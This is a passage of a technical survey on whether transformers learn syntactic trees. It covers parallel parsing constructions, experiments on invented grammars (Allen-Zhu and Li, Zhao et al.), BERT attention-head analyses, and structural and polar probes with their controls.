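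Jerad and colleagues use a parallel algorithm that can also cut the tree in the middle, which requires a second kind of item for phrases with a hole in them. For example, "the keys to ___" is a noun phrase if a noun phrase fills the hole. The algorithm can check this and whether "the cabinet" is a noun phrase at the same time. If both are true, "the keys to the cabinet" is a noun phrase. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size, so well-chosen cuts shrink the pieces quickly. A text of 1,000 words takes about 22 rounds plus a constant, even if its tree has hundreds of levels.

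The right place to cut isn't known in advance, so the algorithm uses padding tokens to try every possibility at once. An item with a hole has four boundaries, two for the phrase and two for the hole, which gives about N⁴ such items for a sentence of N words. Each cut adds two more boundaries, so the number of padding tokens is proportional to N⁶, or N⁷ if every head has a causal mask. Even without the constant factor, N⁶ is 64 million padding tokens for a sentence of 20 words.

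The transformer needs far fewer padding tokens for unambiguous grammars, which give every string at most one tree. N³ are enough, or 8,000 for 20 words, but the number of repetitions rises to (log N)². Here the algorithm keeps a growing list of proven items and works out which others follow from them. Because no string has two trees, there is at most one chain of steps from any item to another, so the transformer doesn't need space for alternative derivations. If each rule also has at most one non-terminal on its right-hand side, N² padding tokens and log N repetitions are enough.

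Programming languages often have unambiguous grammars. English doesn't, as "old men and women" shows, so the saving doesn't carry over directly to ordinary sentences.

Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers to recognise six languages. The table gives the best accuracy from five training runs, in percent:

| Language | Fixed number of layers | Repeated layers | Repeated layers and padding |
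| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a's followed by equally many b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| One type of bracket | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Two types of bracket | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, operators between their arguments | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, operators after their arguments | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The gains were modest, at most eight points. The largest was for formulas that put operators after their arguments, which fits the theory, since Jerad and colleagues had proved that repeated layers can handle these without padding. But a model with enough capacity to get every formula right still got a quarter of them wrong. The experiments also used padding only proportional to N, far less than the general proof requires.

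The bracket results show an even clearer gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn. Under assumptions that differ from Hahn's, Hayakawa and Sato proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise correctly nested brackets of any number of types, if the precision of its numbers grows with the length of the string. The trained models with a fixed number of layers reached 85 and 83 percent.

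### Different attention, same brackets

When training does succeed, the network may not resemble the one in the proof. In 2020, Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues found attention heads in two-layer transformers trained on brackets that attended to the latest open bracket. Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction does the same, and they offered it as an explanation for Ebrahimi's finding. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues tested how typical this pattern is.

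Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a depth limit of four. All of the models, including those without positional encodings, predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy. But most didn't attend mainly to the latest open bracket, and their attention patterns varied with their random initial weights. To measure this variation, the researchers summed the squared differences between the attention weights of pairs of models on one string. Over 40 sets of initial weights, the average was 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

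They also proved that the second layer can do without selective attention altogether. What it needs is for each matched pair of brackets to cancel out, since a pair that has already closed shouldn't affect what comes next. Suppose the first layer has recorded each bracket's type and level, an opening bracket contributes a vector for that combination, and its closing partner contributes the same vector with a minus sign. After `( [ ] ( )`, the sum is

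(round, 1) + (square, 2) − (square, 2) + (round, 2) − (round, 2) = (round, 1)

Only the round bracket on level 1 is left, so the next closing bracket must be round. This resembles Smolensky's sum of bindings, with the bracket type as the filler and the level as the role. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens can compute the sum (divided by the number of tokens), and the feed-forward part can use it to find the answer. Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights this way, trained everything else, and got over 99 percent accuracy.

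These attention weights would show no links between brackets, although the network follows the nesting almost perfectly, because the information is in the values that the head adds up. A missing tree pattern in the attention is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent the tree. Inspecting weight matrices one at a time can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers can share any given weight matrix and still compute different functions.

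Wen and colleagues' models also hadn't learned the general rule, and their accuracy fell well short of perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. The researchers then added a training penalty for any change in the model's predictions for a string when a block of fully matched brackets was placed in front of it. This pushed matched pairs towards cancelling out, and the models did better on long strings. Ordinary training had produced a solution that worked at the lengths it covered, even though weights that work at every length exist.

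## GPT-style models trained on invented grammars

Sentences don't mark their phrases the way brackets do. For a harder test, researchers write their own context-free grammar, generate millions of strings from it and train a transformer on the strings alone. They know the true tree of every string, whereas for English they would need human annotators to supply it. They can also choose rules under which a few neighbouring symbols aren't enough to identify a phrase. Because the symbols have no meaning, the transformer can't use meaning to infer the tree.

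Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) is the most detailed study of this kind. They argue that researchers can recognise an algorithm inside a network only if they already know one that solves the task, as they do for context-free grammars.

### Grammars that defeat local guessing

Allen-Zhu and Li's five main grammars each have seven levels. The top level is the start symbol, the next five levels have three non-terminals each, and the bottom level has the symbols 1, 2 and 3, which make up the strings. Every rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols from the next level down, so the longest possible string has 3⁶ = 729 symbols. Half the strings of the hardest grammar have between 191 and 302 symbols, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this grammar can produce more than 10⁸⁰ different strings.

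The names of the non-terminals are also numbers. Some of the rules near the bottom of one grammar are:

- 11 → 8 8 | 9 7 | 9 7 7
- 8 → 1 2 | 3 1 1 | 3 3 1
- 9 → 1 1 | 3 3 | 1 2 1

The only way to group every symbol in the string `3 3 1 1 2` is to read `3 3 1` and `1 2` as 8s, which together form an 11. A parser that accepts the first match it finds would instead group `3 3` and `1 1` as 9s and have a 2 left over. The correct grouping at the start of the string therefore depends on its last symbol.

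Grammars with fewer symbols are more ambiguous in this way, because the same short sequence can belong to more kinds of phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried grammars with up to 81 symbols per level and found them extremely easy for transformers to learn.

### Parsing with a table

The standard algorithm is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. A parser of this type keeps a table of which stretches of the string can form which non-terminals. For `3 3 1 1 2`, the table is:

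| Positions | Symbols | Can form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | `3 3` | 9 |
| 3–4 | `1 1` | 9 |
| 4–5 | `1 2` | 8 |
| 1–3 | `3 3 1` | 8 |
| 2–4 | `3 1 1` | 8 |
| 1–5 | `3 3 1 1 2` | 11 |

The parser starts with the short stretches. To find out whether positions 1–5 can form an 11, it tries each place to split them and checks whether the table already contains the parts, which it does for the split after position 3. The entries for positions 1–2, 3–4 and 2–4 are correct but aren't part of the whole string's tree. Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries in that tree the backbone. The number of steps grows with the cube of the string's length, while the number of possible trees grows exponentially.

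A model that generates strings also has to determine which symbols can come next. Suppose it has produced `3 3 1 1` as part of an 11. The first three symbols, `3 3 1`, form an 8, so the rule 11 → 8 8 requires a second 8. The only rule for 8 that starts with 1 is 8 → 1 2, so the next symbol must be 2. If the phrase is instead a 10, which the grammar can rewrite as 8 9 9, the next symbol can be 1 or 2, because a 9 can be `1 1` or `1 2 1`. The prediction depends on both the phrases already completed and the phrases that higher-level rules still require.

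### Generated strings and positional encodings

Allen-Zhu and Li used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters. They trained each network on 4.9 billion symbols from one grammar. They then had it generate strings, either from nothing or from the first 50 symbols of a new string, and checked the results with a dynamic-programming parser.

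An early abstract of *Physics of Language Models* describes the accuracy as near-perfect. That holds for most combinations of model and grammar, but according to a later appendix, the original GPT-2 design, which uses absolute positions, didn't learn the two hardest grammars well.

To rule out memorisation, Allen-Zhu and Li used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. So if a sample of M items contains no repeats, the number of possible items is probably at least of the order of M². The researchers found no repeats among the sequences of symbols four levels below the start symbol in 20,000 generated strings. This implied hundreds of millions of possible sequences, more than the network has parameters.

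They also compared five types of attention. Besides absolute, relative and rotary encoding, they trained two models whose attention ignores content. In the position-only model, the weights depend only on the distance between tokens, and training sets them. In the uniform model, each of eight heads takes a plain average over a fixed number of preceding tokens, from 1 to 255. The table shows how far each model's next-symbol probabilities were from the true ones, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

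| Attention | Easiest of the five grammars | Hardest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | 0.00008 | 0.00455 |
| Relative | 0.00011 | 0.00043 |
| Rotary | 0.00009 | 0.00060 |
| Position-only | 0.00009 | 0.00093 |
| Uniform | 0.00004 | 0.00112 |

On the two hardest grammars, the error with absolute positions is about ten times the error with relative ones. Rules such as 8 → 3 3 1 apply anywhere in a string, which favours encodings that represent the distance between tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so the smaller gap between relative and rotary encoding could be due to chance.

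Even uniform attention beat the original GPT-2 design. Content matters more when the tokens are ambiguous. In another experiment, each bottom-level symbol stood for a set of words, and some words belonged to more than one set. With 90 equally likely words, 98 percent of the relative model's strings were correct, compared with 96 percent for rotary, 90 percent for position-only and 73 percent for absolute encoding. With 300 words, all four models scored close to 100 percent.

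### Reading the tree from the vectors

The training data contained no non-terminals. To find out whether the networks had inferred them, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear probe on the last layer's vectors. For each symbol in a string, the probe predicted the non-terminal above it at every level of the tree. It could combine vectors from the whole string, but only with weights that depended on position.

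For the relative model on the hardest grammar, the probe was right 100 percent of the time at the lowest level of non-terminals and 92 to 98 percent at the four levels above. On an untrained network, it was right 45 to 71 percent of the time. A stricter probe, limited to the vectors at a phrase's last symbol and the symbols next to it, could also identify the phrase. The information is therefore located about where a left-to-right parser could first determine that the phrase is complete.

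Another probe predicted where phrases ended. At the highest level, it was 99.8 percent accurate on the trained network and 99.4 percent accurate on an untrained one. Both figures are high because high-level phrases end so rarely that "no" is nearly always the right answer. One level above the lowest, the trained network had a clear advantage, with 98.8 percent accuracy against 85.6 percent.

The probe could recover the lower levels earlier in training. After 2,500 of 100,000 steps, it identified the lowest non-terminals in the absolute model 99.5 percent of the time, but did no better on the top two levels than it did with an untrained network. By the end of training, it reached 88 and 86 percent on those levels.

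Allen-Zhu and Li also trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to fill in masked symbols. The probe's accuracy was 99.6 percent at the second-lowest level but only 77.5 percent at the highest. They suggest that a masked symbol can usually be inferred from about 20 symbols around it, so this task rarely requires the network to build the upper part of the tree.

### Attention between the ends of phrases

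In `3 3 1 1 2`, a parser has to join the 8 that ends at position 3 with the 8 that ends at position 5. If the network stores each phrase near its last symbol, information must move from position 3 to position 5. An attention head that moves it would attend from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for such heads, first subtracting each head's average weight at every distance because most heads prefer certain distances. The remaining attention favoured the ends of phrases, especially links from one phrase end to the nearest earlier one. Different layers did this for different levels of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li call the probes and the attention patterns together "strong evidence" that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming. The transformer that Nandakumar and colleagues built by hand stores the same table entries in its neurons.

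This evidence is correlational, because Allen-Zhu and Li didn't erase a non-terminal from a vector or block a head to see whether the next prediction changed. They also probed only for the backbone. A left-to-right parser has to keep `3 3` as a possible 9 until a later symbol rules it out, so probing for candidates that are later rejected would help distinguish dynamic programming from other ways of finding the right tree.

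Comparing types of attention is closer to an intervention, because it involves training the network without a particular mechanism. The position-only model can't favour the ends of phrases, since its attention weights are the same for every string. Yet on the hardest grammar, the probe identified the top-level non-terminals from this model's vectors 93.9 percent of the time, about the same as for the relative model. The vectors can therefore contain the tree without attention to phrase ends. The feed-forward layers can do much of the computation on information that arrives from fixed distances, much as Wen and colleagues' models could follow brackets with uniform attention. Attention to content may explain why the relative model's predictions are still closer to the true probabilities. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention "surprisingly effective".

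### Masked words and the inside-outside algorithm

A table of what is possible can't tell a model how likely each possibility is. The inside-outside algorithm replaces the yes-or-no entries with probabilities. The inside probability of a non-terminal A over positions i to j is the probability that A, rewritten at random according to the grammar, produces exactly those symbols:

α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → B C] × α(B, i, k) × α(C, k + 1, j)

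The sum runs over all rules for A and all places k to split the stretch. This version is for rules with two symbols on the right-hand side.

If each of the three rules for 8 and each rule for 11 has probability 1/3, then `3 3 1` and `1 2` each have an inside probability of 1/3 as an 8. The inside probability of `3 3 1 1 2` as an 11 is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The outside probability covers the rest of the string. For positions 4–5 as an 8, it is the probability that an 11 produces `3 3 1` followed by an 8, which is 1/9. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities for these positions gives 1/27, the same as the probability of the whole string, so they are certain to form an 8.

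The inside-outside algorithm also solves BERT's training task, predicting masked words. If the second symbol is missing, as in `3 _ 1 1 2`, it could be a 3, which makes `3 3 1`, or a 1, which makes `3 1 1`. Both complete strings have probability 1/27, and a 2 is impossible, so the best prediction is 50 percent for 3 and 50 percent for 1. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) proves that on text from a probabilistic grammar, no method can predict masked words better than inside-outside. Training therefore rewards a network for matching the algorithm's probabilities, whatever method it uses to compute them.

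Zhao and colleagues also constructed a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm. Its first layer computes inside probabilities for pairs of words, the next for stretches of three words, and so on. The second half of the network computes outside probabilities, from the longest stretches to the shortest. Each head attends to a fixed distance, and every non-terminal needs its own head. For a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank and a sentence of 25 words, the construction needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers.

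A reduced construction tracks only the most common non-terminals. It needs 15 heads per layer and vectors of 1,275 numbers, but it still needs 51 layers. Its trees for Penn Treebank sentences get an F1 score of 71, compared with 79 for the full algorithm. F1 combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found.

Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on artificial text from an English-based grammar. The text had English-like structure but lacked the links in meaning between words that could help a probe guess the tree. A linear probe recovered trees from the 12-layer model with an F1 score of 71, compared with 82 for the inside-outside algorithm. No probe reached 41 when using the vectors from before the first layer.

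They then used probes to predict the probability, as computed by the algorithm, that each stretch of words is a phrase. The linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values for two-word stretches, but only 0.51 for ten-word stretches. A small neural network probe did better, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.77. However, in a similar comparison on the trees, the stronger probe was also better at learning random labels, so some of its advantage may come from the probe itself.

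A model with only three layers had an F1 score of 70, nearly as high as the 12-layer model's. Three layers are far too few for a construction that extends the stretches by one word per layer. The trained models contain information that resembles the algorithm's results, but they must have computed it another way. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the models do a form of approximate parsing.

### Filtering a tree level by level

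Grammars with variable trees are hard to analyse mathematically, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a fixed tree. In its main experiments, every string consists of the 16 leaves of a binary tree with four levels of branching. The same four symbols occur at every level, and each pair of children has only one possible parent. When the shape of the tree is known, the inside-outside algorithm simplifies to belief propagation, which passes probabilities up and down the branches and gives the exact probability of any missing symbol.

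Their filtering procedure removes relationships from the top of the tree downwards. A number k sets how much it removes:

- With k = 0, the generator uses the full tree.
- With k = 2, it draws the four symbols two levels below the root independently, each with the same probability given the root as before. It then continues normally. Symbols within a block of four keep their usual relationships, but different blocks are connected only through the root.
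- With k = 4, it draws all 16 symbols of the string independently, given the root.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained encoders with four layers and one head per layer, either to name the root or to fill in a masked symbol. With enough data, the models came close to the exact probabilities of every option. Models trained to name the root of filtered strings and then tested on unfiltered ones were as accurate as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the strings were filtered. This match is more informative about the models' method than high accuracy alone, because many methods can be equally accurate, but fewer would lose the same amount of accuracy under each kind of filtering.

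Filtering also showed the order in which the models learned. Early in training on full trees, their predictions were closest to those of belief propagation with k = 4, which uses only each symbol's link to the root. The predictions then moved towards k = 3, k = 2 and so on, as the models learned relationships over longer distances. This bottom-up order matches what Allen-Zhu and Li found with probes.

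The attention maps, averaged over 10,000 strings, changed with the training data. For masked-symbol models trained with k = 4, the weights were nearly uniform. With k = 3, the models attended mainly to neighbouring symbols, and with less filtering the blocks in the maps grew larger. In models trained on full trees, the early layers connected close neighbours and the later layers connected larger blocks, the same order in which belief propagation moves up the tree. The probe results were consistent with this. Probes could recover ancestors from a layer's vectors up to a height about equal to the layer's number, and were less accurate for higher ancestors.

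Removing one level of the tree from the training data changes both the attention and the errors, so the structure of the data must produce the blocks. However, Garnier-Brun and colleagues didn't alter the attention of a trained model, so the maps don't show whether its predictions depend on the blocks. They wrote down weights for a four-layer transformer that carries out belief propagation exactly, with attention that depends only on position, but they don't claim that training finds the same weights. On the root task, three layers did about as well as four.

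Because the tree always has the same shape, an attention head can find the other half of a block by counting positions. The models have to infer the hidden symbols but not the tree's shape, and inferring the shape is a large part of understanding a sentence.

### From invented grammars to English

Allen-Zhu and Li's strings vary in shape, but unlike English, their main grammars have a uniform depth and no recursion, as do those of Nandakumar and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on 15 grammars whose branches differ in length, and report that the models learned these well, especially with relative or rotary encoding. The probes worked on the five grammars that nearly always give a string only one tree. In the other ten, many strings have several trees, as "old men and women" does in English, so there is no single correct tree for a probe to find.

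English is easier in other respects. The Penn Treebank grammar produces strings of 28 symbols on average, and neighbouring words often reveal which phrase they belong to. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with only 135,000 parameters on parts of speech from a trimmed version of this grammar, it generated correct strings about 95 percent of the time. A network trained on real text may therefore need much less than a complete parsing table, even if its design would allow it to learn one.

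Real text also contains mistakes. When the researchers randomly replaced about 15 percent of the symbols in a 50-symbol opening, models trained on clean strings continued correctly only about 30 percent of the time. Adding similar errors to the training data raised this to about 79 percent.

*Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) tested parsing more directly, by training transformers to output the tree itself, which the CKY algorithm finds by dynamic programming. The transformers matched or outperformed comparable CKY-based parsers on standard benchmarks. But on randomly generated grammars, their performance declined as ambiguity increased, which suggests that they hadn't fully captured the algorithm. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks handled a great deal of ambiguity, but each was trained on billions of symbols from a single grammar.

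*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that, across studies of artificial languages, transformers do well on many languages but have difficulty with recursion. In *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) accept that transformers approximately implement the inside half of the inside-outside algorithm, but object that earlier studies don't explain how transformers learn it or how much data they need. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also examines how the computation develops.

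## BERT: attention heads that follow grammar, and distances that follow trees

Some of the earliest evidence about trees inside a transformer trained on real text comes from two 2019 Stanford papers on BERT. BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English, and its training data contained no trees. One paper examined BERT's attention weights and the other examined its token vectors. Both checked their results against Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, converted to dependency trees.

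Researchers have since repeated the vector test on models newer than BERT, including Llama 2, Mistral and ModernBERT. The attention accuracies below are for the smaller version of BERT only.

### Scoring an attention head on a relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used each of BERT's 144 attention heads to predict grammatical links between words. For each word in a sentence, the prediction was the other word that received the most attention from it. They counted how often these predictions matched the treebank for each type of link, such as the link from a determiner to its noun. They scored each head in both directions, from the dependent word to the word it depends on and the reverse.

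Many links are easy to guess from position alone, because a determiner often comes right before its noun. The baseline therefore always picks the word at a fixed offset, using the best offset for each relation. For direct objects this is two words to the left, which is correct for "lost the keys". The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
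| Particle to verb ("gave *up*") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("*cabinet* door") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A head that always attends at the same distance can't beat the best fixed offset, so the gap between the columns measures how much the head gains from something other than distance. For nouns that modify nouns, the gain is practically zero, and a head that always attended one word to the right would do as well. BERT has heads like that. Five put more than half their attention on the next token on average, and four do the same for the previous token. For direct objects, the gain is 47 points, which must come from the content of the tokens.

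A head can use the content of words without representing a tree, though. For example, a head that attended to the nearest verb on the left would find the verb for most direct objects, but it would fail on "she gave the guard who slept the keys", where the nearest verb to "keys" is "slept". Clark and colleagues didn't compare the heads with such a rule, so their baseline rules out fixed distances but not simple rules about nearby words. The link from subject to verb, which matters for "the keys to the cabinet are", is also one of the less reliable ones, with a gain of only 13 points.

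A head's softmax weights have to sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing when the relation it tracks is absent. In the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator token that BERT's input format places at the end of each text. Clark and colleagues found that this token receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, and that small changes in the attention to it hardly affect BERT's predictions. They suggest that a head attends to this token when its relation is absent so that the head has little effect.

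### From single heads to a whole tree

No single head recovers the whole tree. The best one is only about eight points better than always choosing the next word on the right. This is expected if heads specialise, since a head that links objects to verbs helps little with determiners.

To measure how much syntax the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the heads' attention weights. It predicts which word each word depends on by taking a weighted sum, over all the heads, of the attention between the two words in both directions. It was right 61 percent of the time. A second version also used GloVe vectors, which are pretrained word vectors that ignore context, to weight the heads differently for each pair of words. For "the" and "cat", for example, it could give more weight to the determiner head. This version was right 77 percent of the time.

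Part of that score comes from the words themselves. A classifier given only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words reached 58 percent, so BERT's attention added 19 points. Attention from a version of BERT with mostly random weights gave only 30 percent, even with the GloVe vectors, so the useful patterns come from training.

### A distance that follows the tree

The other 2019 paper looked for the tree in the geometry of the token vectors. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether words that are close in the tree are also close in some part of the vector space. A vector has to hold much besides grammar, so they didn't expect the full vectors to show this. Their structural probe first applies a linear map B, a table of numbers that multiplies each vector, and then measures the squared distance:

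d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are BERT's vectors for words i and j, and ‖ ‖² means squaring every entry and adding up the results. The same map has to work for every sentence. Training adjusts only B, so as to minimise

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | t(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where t(i, j) is the number of links between the two words in the treebank's tree. The inner sum covers all pairs of words in a sentence of n words, and the outer sum covers all sentences. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating.

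The probe turns the distances into a tree by computing a minimum spanning tree. One way to do this is to link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop.

Take the sentence "Old keys in drawers rust". "Keys" depends on "rust", "old" and "in" depend on "keys", and "drawers" depends on "in". Suppose the map turns BERT's vectors into these (the numbers are invented):

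| Word | Vector after the map | Links to "rust" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| in | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| drawers | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| rust | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The difference between the vectors for "drawers" and "rust" is (1, 0, 1, 1), so their squared distance is 3, although the words are next to each other in the sentence. "Keys" is three words from "rust" but has a squared distance of 1. For all ten pairs, the squared distance equals the number of links between the two words in the tree. The four pairs at distance 1 are the tree's four links, and together they form the spanning tree.

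If the map instead puts "drawers" at (0, 0, 0, 1), its squared distance to "rust" falls from 3 to 1 and its squared distance to "in" rises from 1 to 3, while the other distances stay the same. The spanning tree then attaches "drawers" to "rust", so three of its four links are correct. Two pairs are now off by 2 each. The training objective counts every pair in both orders, so the sentence adds 8/25, or 0.32, to the total that training minimizes.

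Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones and left the reason open, but the example suggests one. Each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words k links apart is k. Ordinary distances can't represent this tree exactly. "Old", "in" and "rust" are each one link from "keys" and two links from one another, so "keys" would have to lie halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible for three separate points.

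Distances alone don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Depth, the number of links between a word and the root, does show this, because the dependent word is the deeper of the two. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second map, which transforms each word's vector so that its squared length approximates the word's depth.

### How much of the tree the probe finds

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by the percentage of the treebank's links that it recovered, ignoring their direction. They also checked how often the depth version identified the root of the sentence:

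| Source of the tree | Links recovered | Root found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| A chain linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Nearly half the links in English join neighbouring words, and the probe recovers about 60 percent of links from a network with random weights. BERT's training adds roughly another 20 points.

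ELMo, an LSTM, scores only a few points below BERT. So a recurrent network can learn nearly the same distances from text without attention.

The map also needs few dimensions. Scores stopped improving once the mapped vectors had 64 to 128 entries, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the original vectors. The mapped space doesn't grow with the depth of the tree, unlike the space for Smolensky's exact tensor products, but the probe misses about a fifth of the links.

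How much of the tree BERT appears to encode depends partly on the probe. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) reports better results with a non-linear map, which suggests that BERT encodes some of the syntax in a form that a linear map misses. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a simple parser trained on the same kind of vectors recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, though another measure favoured the probe. Hewitt and Manning had expected more complex probes to parse better, but they chose a restricted one to test whether a single distance encodes how far apart all pairs of words are in the tree.

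### The type and direction of a link

"The cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" have dependency trees of the same shape, so distances alone can't distinguish the subject from the object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the direction from one word's vector to another's contains the missing information. Its polar probe is also a single linear map, trained on the distance objective and a second objective that rewards making links of the same type parallel and links of different types perpendicular. The probe identifies a link's type by comparing it with the average link of each type, and identifies the dependent by whether the link points the same way as that average or the opposite way.

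In the worked example, the link from "rust" to its subject runs along the first axis and the link from "keys" to its adjective along the second. But the two objectives conflict if a word has two dependents of the same type. In "old rusty keys", both adjectives would have to be one step from "keys" in the same direction, which would put them at the same point, with a distance of 0 between them instead of 2. The map therefore can't meet both objectives exactly, though this seems to do little harm. On Llama 2, a GPT-style model with 7 billion parameters, the polar probe recovered as many links as the structural probe.

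A stricter score counts a link only if its type and direction are also correct. On web texts with hand-annotated trees, the polar probe scored 70.2 percent for the larger BERT, 62.9 percent for Llama 2 and 60.6 percent for Mistral 7B. For Llama 2, this was nearly twice the structural probe's score. BERT may have scored higher than these much larger models because their causal mask prevents a subject from attending to a verb that comes after it.

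As a control, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on a model with random weights. They measured how well the angle between two links predicted whether the links were of the same type. The random model scored 50 percent, which is chance, and the trained models scored 95 percent. The original vectors, without any map, scored 80 percent, probably because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech form clusters. Much of the information about link types may therefore come from the kinds of words rather than their places in the sentence.

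### Near links and far links in newer models

An average over a whole treebank can hide systematic failures, because most links are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested both probes on Llama 2, Mistral and the larger BERT, using 80,000 generated sentences that varied one factor at a time. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. Accuracy also fell with depth, and for links ten levels down in natural sentences, the probes did little better than the original vectors without a map.

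The probes failed even on simple sentences with one prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They tended to link the verb to the noun next to it, more often when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. Agreement errors are usually more common when the nouns differ in number, but in this task the verb's form is already in the sentence, so a noun that doesn't match it is easier to rule out.

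*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the original work, shows a more favourable result. In all four example sentences, which have increasing numbers of attractors, the probe on the larger BERT kept the subject close to its verb, although it got other parts of the trees wrong. The tests on generated sentences are stronger evidence than these four examples, which Hewitt presents as an illustration.

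The most recent repetition, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026), trained structural probes on five models: the smaller BERT, DeBERTa-v3, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. BERT still had the highest score, about three points above GPT-J. In all five models, accuracy fell with distance, steeply over the first few words and then more slowly. The models use learned position tables, relative encoding or rotary encoding, so this drop doesn't depend on one type of positional encoding.

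Vigneaux and colleagues also scored each of 42 relations separately. The probe did best on fixed combinations, such as a passive verb and its auxiliary, and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". The average and spread of the distances between linked words, together with the variety of words that can govern the relation, accounted for about 74 percent of the differences in accuracy between relations. Accuracy tended to be lower when that variety was greater. Vigneaux and colleagues read this as a limit on abstraction, because the words involved shouldn't matter if the models represented each relation fully abstractly.

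### Does the tree come from the probe?

One objection is that a probe may memorise its answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this in part-of-speech tagging by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might count as a determiner wherever it occurs. The same probe is then trained to predict these random tags. If it scores well on this control task, it can memorise words, and a high score on the real task is weak evidence that the representations encode parts of speech. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Common probes on ELMo were not selective, and simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

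Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a random task can reveal only what the probe has learned, because a vector that identifies a word also contains everything needed to look up its random tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still applies versions of the method to probes on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, for a question unrelated to grammar.

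The structural probe's baseline results counter much of the objection. If the probe had memorised which words tend to go together, it should have done well on ELMo's context-free word vectors, which still identify the words, but it recovered only 26.8 percent of the links from them.

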